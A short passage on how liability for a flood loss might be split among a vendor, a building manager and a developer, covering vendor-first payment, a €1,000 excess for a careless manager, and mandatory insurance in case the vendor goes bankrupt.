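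This approach moves the argument about 52 days of logs to the parties that have them, and puts the immediate cost on the company best able to stop the next flood. However, the vendor might decide that suing a customer for €14,000 was bad for business, and the manager would then have less reason to read the weekly report. One remedy would be to have the manager always bear the first €1,000 of a loss they carelessly contributed to, like the excess on a car insurance policy.

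Having the vendor pay first also works only if the vendor has the money. If it went bankrupt before paying, the tenant would again have to collect from the manager and the developer, so a law that required vendors to pay first would have to require them to carry insurance.
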